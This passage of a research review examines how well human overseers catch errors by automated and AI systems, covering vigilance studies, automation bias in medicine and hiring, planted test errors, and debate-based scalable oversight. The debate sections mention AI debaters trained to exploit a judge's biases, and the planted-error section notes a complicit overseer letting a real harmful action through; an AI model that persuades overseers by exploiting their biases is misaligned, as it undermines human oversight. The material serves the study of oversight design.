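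A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the message made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when the message came. Telling participants to be on high alert because a simulated aircraft was entering a danger zone made no difference. These results gave organisations that rely on people to watch a system an early reason to prefer short shifts to stern instructions.

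Researchers still disagree about what gets worse during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of experimenters found a stricter criterion and another pair found lower sensitivity. A 1977 survey of the literature mainly favored the criterion explanation. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity had fallen in most of them.

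In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many such falls are measurement artifacts. Modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that people raise almost no false alarms, so the false alarm rate cannot drop much further. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 4 might catch 84% of dangerous commands and raise about one false alarm per 1,000 safe ones. If the reviewer adopted a stricter criterion and caught only 50%, the false alarms would go from one to none, a change that could not be distinguished from chance.

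Thomson's team tested the argument by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals in a stream of words. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of other animals, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Later work added a third possibility, the lapse, in which the person briefly stops responding to the task. The 2025 review concludes that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that rejecting them all would go too far.

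The mammogram readers' recall fell in the FALCON study, but recall counts only hits, so the readers may have seen less, demanded more evidence or had lapses of attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites another mammography study in which sensitivity did not fall with time.

### When targets are rare

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* separates vigilance tasks from screening tasks by how long the signal stays available. Mackworth's signal vanished if nobody noticed it, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Watching a running agent resembles a vigilance task, while approving commands is closer to screening because the prompt remains until the overseer answers it.

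But unlimited time does not prevent misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers also show this low-prevalence effect. North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, about as rare as one dangerous command in 300.

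People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies of baggage screening in which low prevalence reduced both hits and false alarms, sped up "absent" answers and led people to look at fewer objects. This pattern suggests that people search for less time and also require more evidence before reporting a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare, so they miss targets that appear during those lapses.

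Many obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Filming participants improved their detection overall, but the effect of rarity remained. Studies disagree on whether adding a second searcher helps.

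One change of instructions did remove the low-prevalence effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. But this method flags an item in every image, and the effect returned when another team added the question "is it actually a target?" A developer asked to name the riskiest of 20 commands would probably run into the same problem, because somebody still has to decide whether to block that command.

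### When the machine is usually right

The people in these experiments had one task and no help from a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied something closer to ordinary supervision, in two experiments with 40 people using a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults. They had to step in whenever it missed one.

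The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either about 88% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults the automation missed, compared with 82% for those with variable reliability. The other 16 participants had only the engine gauges to watch and caught nearly every fault, whatever the automation's reliability.

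The gauges were therefore readable, and people could watch them when they had nothing else to do. But they stopped checking when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently. Most developers supervising a coding agent are in that position. It would be strange to make an AI system less predictable just to keep people alert, though occasional planted failures might have some of the same effect.

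### Four hours with little to do

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, asked people to supervise several simulated drones for four hours. Software planned the drones' routes, sometimes imperfectly, and needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers filmed the operators to see when they were paying attention. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the simulation needed human input 5% of the time, but operators kept themselves busy with it 11% of the time.

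On average, operators spent almost half of the session distracted. The best performer was attentive for most of it. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the time, and seemed to manage this by switching back to the drones at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. (A later paper from the same laboratory puts the second-best operator's figure at about 45%.)

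These results do not show that distraction helps. The best operator was still the one who paid the most attention, and the researchers noticed the switching strategy only after looking at who had done well. When they tried to teach it, the results were disappointing. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested nine students in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look back at the screen. The chimes brought no average improvement, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little to correct. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, which is suggestive but is only one person.

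The drone study is evidence against designs that work only if the overseer never looks away, since even very good operators looked away for long stretches. A more realistic design would require attention at particular moments, signal those moments clearly and leave enough time to respond. It would still need another safeguard against errors that the system fails to detect, since these would trigger no alert.

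### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car in Tempe had neither a timely warning nor any such protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, in case of a false alarm. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

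The safety driver had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The second-best drone operator was distracted for a similar share of the time, which did almost no harm to performance in the simulation. The driver looked up about a second before the crash, too late to prevent it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

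Investigators named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and some months before the crash it had stopped sending a second employee in each car. The crash shows that a last-moment alarm helps little when the person needs several seconds to take in the situation, though a single crash cannot show how often safety drivers look away.

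### Depleted or bored?

According to resource theories, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental supply. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep made the decline worse. According to underload theories, the work is so dull that attention drifts to other thoughts. There is evidence for these theories too, since people sometimes do better when a task becomes more varied or they have a second one to do.

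Both explanations could be true of different jobs. In one study, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady in between, though other researchers have not always reproduced this. Another family of theories attributes the decline to shifting priorities rather than a depleted mental resource. In these theories, people weigh the value of continuing against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, and gradually come to favor the alternatives as the watch goes on.

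Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, goes further and argues that the decline is largely a product of enforced monitoring. On this view, psychologists put people in front of tedious displays that they would never choose to watch, take away their control over the task, and then mistake the result for a limit of the human mind. Hemmerich and her co-authors reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance. That reply answers the charge that the effect exists only in laboratories. It is less effective against Hancock's main point, because drivers of automated cars and surveillance crews also have dull monitoring imposed on them. (Surveys of real drone crews, which a later section covers, describe that experience.)

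The theories lead to different remedies. If watching depletes people, they need breaks and easier displays, but if it bores them, an easier display could make things worse, and they need more to do or more control over the pace. Breaks are the safest choice while the dispute continues, since they make sense under either theory and worked in Mackworth's original test.

### Decision fatigue

Overseers who approve commands must decide as well as watch, and a popular theory holds that making decisions is itself exhausting. The best-known evidence for this theory comes from a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reports that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

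Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to succeed whenever they were heard. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce much of the same drop in favourable rulings without being tired.

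Larger field studies have found little or no evidence of decision fatigue. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied bail decisions in a large American city. Release rates declined modestly in the hours before meals. If food and rest had restored the judges, the rates should have recovered afterwards, but they did not. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) examined judgements by staff on a national medical telephone line. They expected tired staff to fall back on their usual answers and to rate cases as more urgent. Neither happened, and in every main test the data favoured "no effect" by a factor of more than 22.

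The parole study is therefore a poor basis for limiting how many decisions an overseer makes in a day. However, these field results are not evidence against the vigilance decrement or the low-prevalence effect. A nurse on a telephone line talks to a new patient every few minutes, which is very different from approving the 300th harmless command. A later section uses direct measurements to examine the separate question of whether catch rates fall over a coding session.

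### Planted test items

If people miss rare targets because they have stopped expecting them, one remedy is to make targets less rare. Many countries require airports to do something like this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

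Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-shaped figures, with a T in 10% of the real images. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 real images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

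A further experiment with 32 students used eye tracking to find out why planted targets helped. They raised the hit rate on real images from 68% to 76%. Students looked sooner at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, but they did not inspect more of each image. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

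The improvement was narrow. In an experiment where students searched for both a T and an O, the 67 who saw only one of the letters as a planted target became better at finding that letter but not the other. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier method that used bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms along with hits. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

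Planted errors in AI outputs would have to closely resemble real ones. A reviewer who often sees planted deletion commands may get quicker at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a command that leaks a password. This is a serious limitation when nobody knows what the next failure will look like. The planted errors would also have to look like ordinary work, or reviewers would learn to recognise the test. Finally, the system would have to block planted commands even when reviewers approved them, so that a miss did no harm.

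Reviewing planted commands could take considerable attention. If one command in 300 is dangerous, raising that share to 10% takes about 32 planted commands for every 300 real ones. If reviewers tire as they do in Turan's model, the extra reviews would use up some of the attention they are meant to improve.

An organisation can also use planted errors, fewer at a time, to measure catch rates during normal work. Usage records rarely show which actions were bad, but the organisation knows exactly which errors it planted. It would need to collect results over several months, because a reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Those results would reveal someone who approves everything without reading, but not a complicit overseer who stops every planted error and lets through the one real action they want to happen.

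## Experiments on reviewers given wrong or discriminatory machine advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured automation bias by planting errors in the advice that reviewers receive. Most participants judge only a few cases and can examine the evidence themselves, so if they still accept wrong advice, fatigue is probably not the main reason.

### From cockpits to clinics

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator. Half of the students had only the instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid erred, the students who had it responded far less often than those without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's team concluded, in a passage quoted by *Black Box Warning*, that automated cues make people less likely to look for other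 information or to think hard about what they already have.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* notes that making people accountable for their decisions reduces many other biases. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether it would also reduce automation bias by making some pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights. It had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

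Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention. A reviewer who has a machine's recommendation can neglect the evidence behind it, much as participants in Parasuraman's simulator study neglected the engine gauges. The reviewer may also look at a fact that contradicts the recommendation but pay too little attention to notice the conflict. According to the summary of this analysis in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks most often when they are under heavy mental load.

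*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, partly supports this account. Automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure made people follow the AI's wrong output more closely. It did not make automation bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference.

Other medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers coped much better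 with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice presumably raised the higher figure. If an inexperienced reader would rate 60% of mammograms correctly without advice, wrong advice lowered that reader's accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. Measuring the harm requires a group that gets no advice, which many experiments lack.

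### A trial with trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from a chatbot's mistakes. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

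Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and left all six unaltered for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

Under the scoring in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against each one, for their top choice and for sensible next steps. A physician could therefore get the diagnosis wrong and still earn a fair number of points.

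Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which is the trial's headline figure. For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points per case after adjustment. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong recommendations, since some participants did not consult the chatbot.

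These are large effects, but they do not show that the physicians would have done better without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The group given flawed advice in Qazi's trial scored well above 42.6%. If that group matched the other one on the three sound cases, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. This comparison is rough, because the two trials involved different physicians and perhaps cases of different difficulty, but it suggests that even advice with a serious error can contain useful material.

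The 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to faulty machine advice. How much it helped is unknown because everyone in the trial received it.

### Machine advice or any advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that Qazi's result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Both groups received advice from the same chatbot, and only the correctness of the advice differed. A physician who read the same errors in a colleague's note might have done just as badly. The trial would need a third group that received the same flawed recommendations under the name of a human specialist. If that group did better than the one that believed the errors came from ChatGPT, the difference would be due to attributing the advice to a machine. A fourth group with no recommendations would show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

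*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had already run a version of the comparison with human advice. It showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

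Inaccurate advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. About 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected the bad advice both times.

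This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, but the evidence is mixed. In a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, participants were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. That study used only correct advice, so it shows that a label can affect how much people use good advice, but not whether the same is true of bad advice.

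Deference is a problem in either case for an organisation that wants its reviewers to catch errors, but the remedy depends on the cause. If people trust machines too much, teaching them how language models fail should help. If they give too much weight to whatever answer they see first, that training may do little, and the organisation should look at when and how the answer appears. The radiologists' scepticism is a reason to be cautious about such training, because it changed their ratings of the advice but not their diagnoses.

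### How often the advice is wrong

Half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Good systems can be wrong much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the model's answer was wrong in 120, or 2.3%. Only 12 of those 120, or about one in 440 of all readings, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

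The one-in-440 figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. The one-in-ten figure is more informative about the pathologists as overseers, but it still doesn't measure how often they catch the AI's mistakes. It counts only errors the AI caused, so it leaves out those a pathologist would have made without it.

Trials with many planted errors and trials of accurate systems could both mislead about how well people catch a machine's errors. When half the recommendations are wrong, participants may well become suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than they would at work. Participants have little reason to suspect an accurate system, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they will miss a larger share of its errors. A low rate of harm in such a trial may therefore mostly reflect the quality of the model rather than the oversight.

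### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The physicians in these trials had no stake in the answer, but a recruiter or loan officer may have preferences about people and can override a machine for bad reasons as well as good ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

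The "applicants" were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

One group decided without AI, another had a "fair" AI whose grades ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told each group with AI what its system did, including that relying on the generic one might lead to discrimination.

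The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI than by relying on their own choices.

The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

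The professionals had said beforehand which kinds of applicants they preferred, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the AI's influence and the person's own bias were roughly additive.

Suppose a German and an Italian candidate are equally good, and a loan officer's preference for Germans raises the German's chance of selection from 50% to 55% (the numbers are invented). A generic AI that favours Germans might raise it to 60%, while a fair AI ignores nationality and leaves it at 55%. Some of the officer's overrides of the fair AI put back a bias that the designers had removed. These overrides would look like independent judgement to someone who sees only the log, so a high override rate is poor evidence of good oversight.

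In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### When people copied the machine

In an American hiring experiment, people followed a biased AI's advice almost exactly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 online participants choose candidates for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had matched the four qualified résumés for quality. A participant who rejected the unqualified candidate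 had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

The table gives the results for high-status jobs. Each percentage is either the share of choices in which white candidates formed the majority or the share of the AI's recommendations that favoured them.

| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
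| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés. Participants' own bias came within about a point of it. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were affected. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

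In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But her own figures show that participants followed the AI nine times in ten even when it recommended only white candidates, which is a very obvious bias.

People followed the AI much more closely in the American experiment than in the European one. The experiments differ in several ways, so the reason is uncertain, but it is most likely the difference in candidates. Wilson's participants had four equally good résumés and no reason of their own to prefer any of them, so the recommendation could determine whom they picked. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income, education and interview score. They had opinions about all of these and treated the AI's grade as one consideration among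 several.

The scoring also contributes to the difference between the two studies' results. Under severe bias, the AI in Wilson's study recommended two candidates from the same group. A participant who accepted both and chose the third freely counted as favouring that group. The European professionals had to choose one person from each pair, so they could not follow the AI and also pick the other applicant.

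Differences between the participants may also matter. Wilson recruited members of the public, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring, and paid them a fixed $8.65. The Europeans were professionals who earned more if they chose well. But money alone cannot explain why the professionals resisted the AI, since following it would have paid better. The warning about discrimination cannot explain it either, because they followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Repeating Wilson's experiment with résumés of unequal quality would be a good test.

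If this explanation is right, a biased AI has most influence on close decisions, which are common when a recruiter has many similar applicants. An overseer is also least likely to notice anything wrong in these decisions. A shortlist with two white candidates and one Black candidate is defensible if all three are qualified, and the bias appears only when someone counts the results of many shortlists. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the European study, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

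### Warning signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in AI. They offered optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge, a prompt meant to influence people without restricting their choices.

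The nudge had two parts. The first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, to give them a realistic starting expectation. The second showed an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages all six cases, so it does not separate the nudge's effect on flawed recommendations from its effect on sound ones. Physicians gained about 15 points on the flawed recommendations if the nudge had no effect on the sound ones, or about 17 if it also made them doubt some sound advice and lose two points there. An organisation would want to know which happened, since a warning that also puts reviewers off sound advice does some harm.

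It is also unclear why the nudge worked. The traffic light may have prompted physicians to think harder, or they may have just followed it. Only the treatment group had the other three models' opinions, so it had better information as well as a reminder to be careful. The light needs only three more model queries per case and very little of the physician's time. But it would be green for an error that all the models share, and a physician who has learned to trust it might then check less than before.

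### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. In the X-ray study, Gaube and her colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague. Seeing advice first can lead them to look for evidence that confirms it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 736 decisions by 46 physicians on dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

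In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 65% of these, so they still often deferred to bad advice after committing to an answer. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared the two orders. Physicians in that trial did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, so average accuracy gives no strong reason to insist on one order.

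Answering first also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone. An organisation can use these records to calculate how often its reviewers give up right answers and how often they correct wrong ones. But this requires a full unaided review of every case. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians without AI took about ten and a half minutes per case. That might be acceptable for a diagnosis, but a developer with hundreds of commands to approve could not work this way.

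### Forced reflection and explanations

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several such designs, including one that made people wait for the AI's recommendation. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, which is a serious drawback if they can choose a different tool or click through the delay.

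The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also had to pause before giving their final answer, to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they found no source that supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

Reflection was therefore least helpful when an error came with convincing evidence. The researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so some of these wrong answers may have been more plausible to begin with. But the gap is large enough to make citations alone a doubtful safeguard. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice. Physicians adopted correct answers 77% of the time when a source seemed to support the answer and 34% when none did.

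*AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation can help a reviewer catch an error only if it reveals the error. Checking also takes time, and a reviewer who already accepts the answer has little reason to check.

### Bias tests and the effort of disagreeing

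Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test took about five minutes and measured how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers already use similar tests in bias training.

Participants who took the test first made choices that went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. Taking the test first significantly changed how job status affected their choices, but none of the specific comparisons between groups was significant. The effect went in a different direction for Asian candidates, whom participants chose less often for low-status jobs. There was no significant evidence that the test made people follow the AI less. People's scores did not help predict their decisions, so an employer could not use the test to pick out unbiased reviewers.

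The effort needed to disagree may be easier to change than the reviewer's attitudes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. In many approval systems, accepting takes one click while refusing means writing a reason or redoing the task, which gives a tired or hurried reviewer one more motive to approve. An organisation that needs written reasons for its records could ask for them after a random sample of all decisions, including approvals.

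## Experiments with non-expert judges of AI answers

Scalable oversight is for people who cannot check an AI system's answer the way a radiologist can check advice against an X-ray. For example, a manager without legal training may have to decide whether an answer about contract law is right, and reading it more carefully won't help much if the manager would not recognise the mistake. Researchers have therefore tested whether protocols, fixed procedures for questioning AI systems or setting them against each other, help such judges.

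### Debate, consultancy and the baseline

Researchers can mark a judge's decisions only if someone knows the right answers, which makes it hard to run experiments on questions that are too difficult for people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, addressed this problem with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then use the model to do the task as well as they can, and only at the end do experts (or an answer key) provide the right answers for marking their work.

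The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. If one debater claims that a contract is void because nobody signed it, the other can quote the clause that lets the parties agree by email. The judge would not have known to look for that clause but can understand it. Irving's team argued that debate would favour the truth as long as exposing a false claim is easier than defending one convincingly.

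Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, as a chatbot does when answering a question.

The choice between these baselines can decide whether a protocol looks good. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability a. A judge who wrongly rejects a share f of its right answers, and has a catch rate of c on its wrong ones, is correct with probability

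a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

A judge who simply defers to the model is correct with probability a. Judging therefore beats deferring only if

c > f × a / (1 − a)

A judge who catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of right ones would score 67.5% if the adviser were right half the time, well above the 50% from always deferring. If the adviser were right 75% of the time, the same judge would score 71.25%, less than the 75% from deferring. To do better than deferring to an adviser that is right 95% of the time, a judge has to catch wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which they reject right ones.

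### Why debate depends on the judge

Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that studying machines alone could not settle whether debate works. AI debaters learn to say whatever persuades the human judge. An honest debater can win by pointing out the judge's bias if the judge is willing to adjust for it. But if the judge enjoys having the bias confirmed, confirming it is the winning strategy, and training will produce debaters who are good at that.

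Debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as their strengths. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this just an intuition and do not claim to know whether people are above it.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed using human debaters to test how well people can judge AI debates, since the AI systems of the time could not yet debate in ordinary language. In one informal trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, who believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second trial, the judge could ask questions throughout. The paper also warns that it should not reassure us when honest debaters beat unpractised liars, because a trained AI debater would have had a lot of practice.

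### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

Bowman and his co-authors tested a simpler setup than debate, in which people could chat freely with an AI assistant while answering questions. Five people answered 100 exam questions from many subjects, and another five answered 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question. On average, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The researchers left the best participant on each task out of these averages because that person had beaten the model without help.

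Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success for debate on a realistic task in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A year earlier, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debates of one or two turns. In the 2023 study, nineteen people, most from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and they could reveal only short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

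The researchers also penalized judges for prolonging a debate. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% added 0.17 points, more than the 0.15-point penalty for three extra rounds. Judges still stopped too soon. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning.

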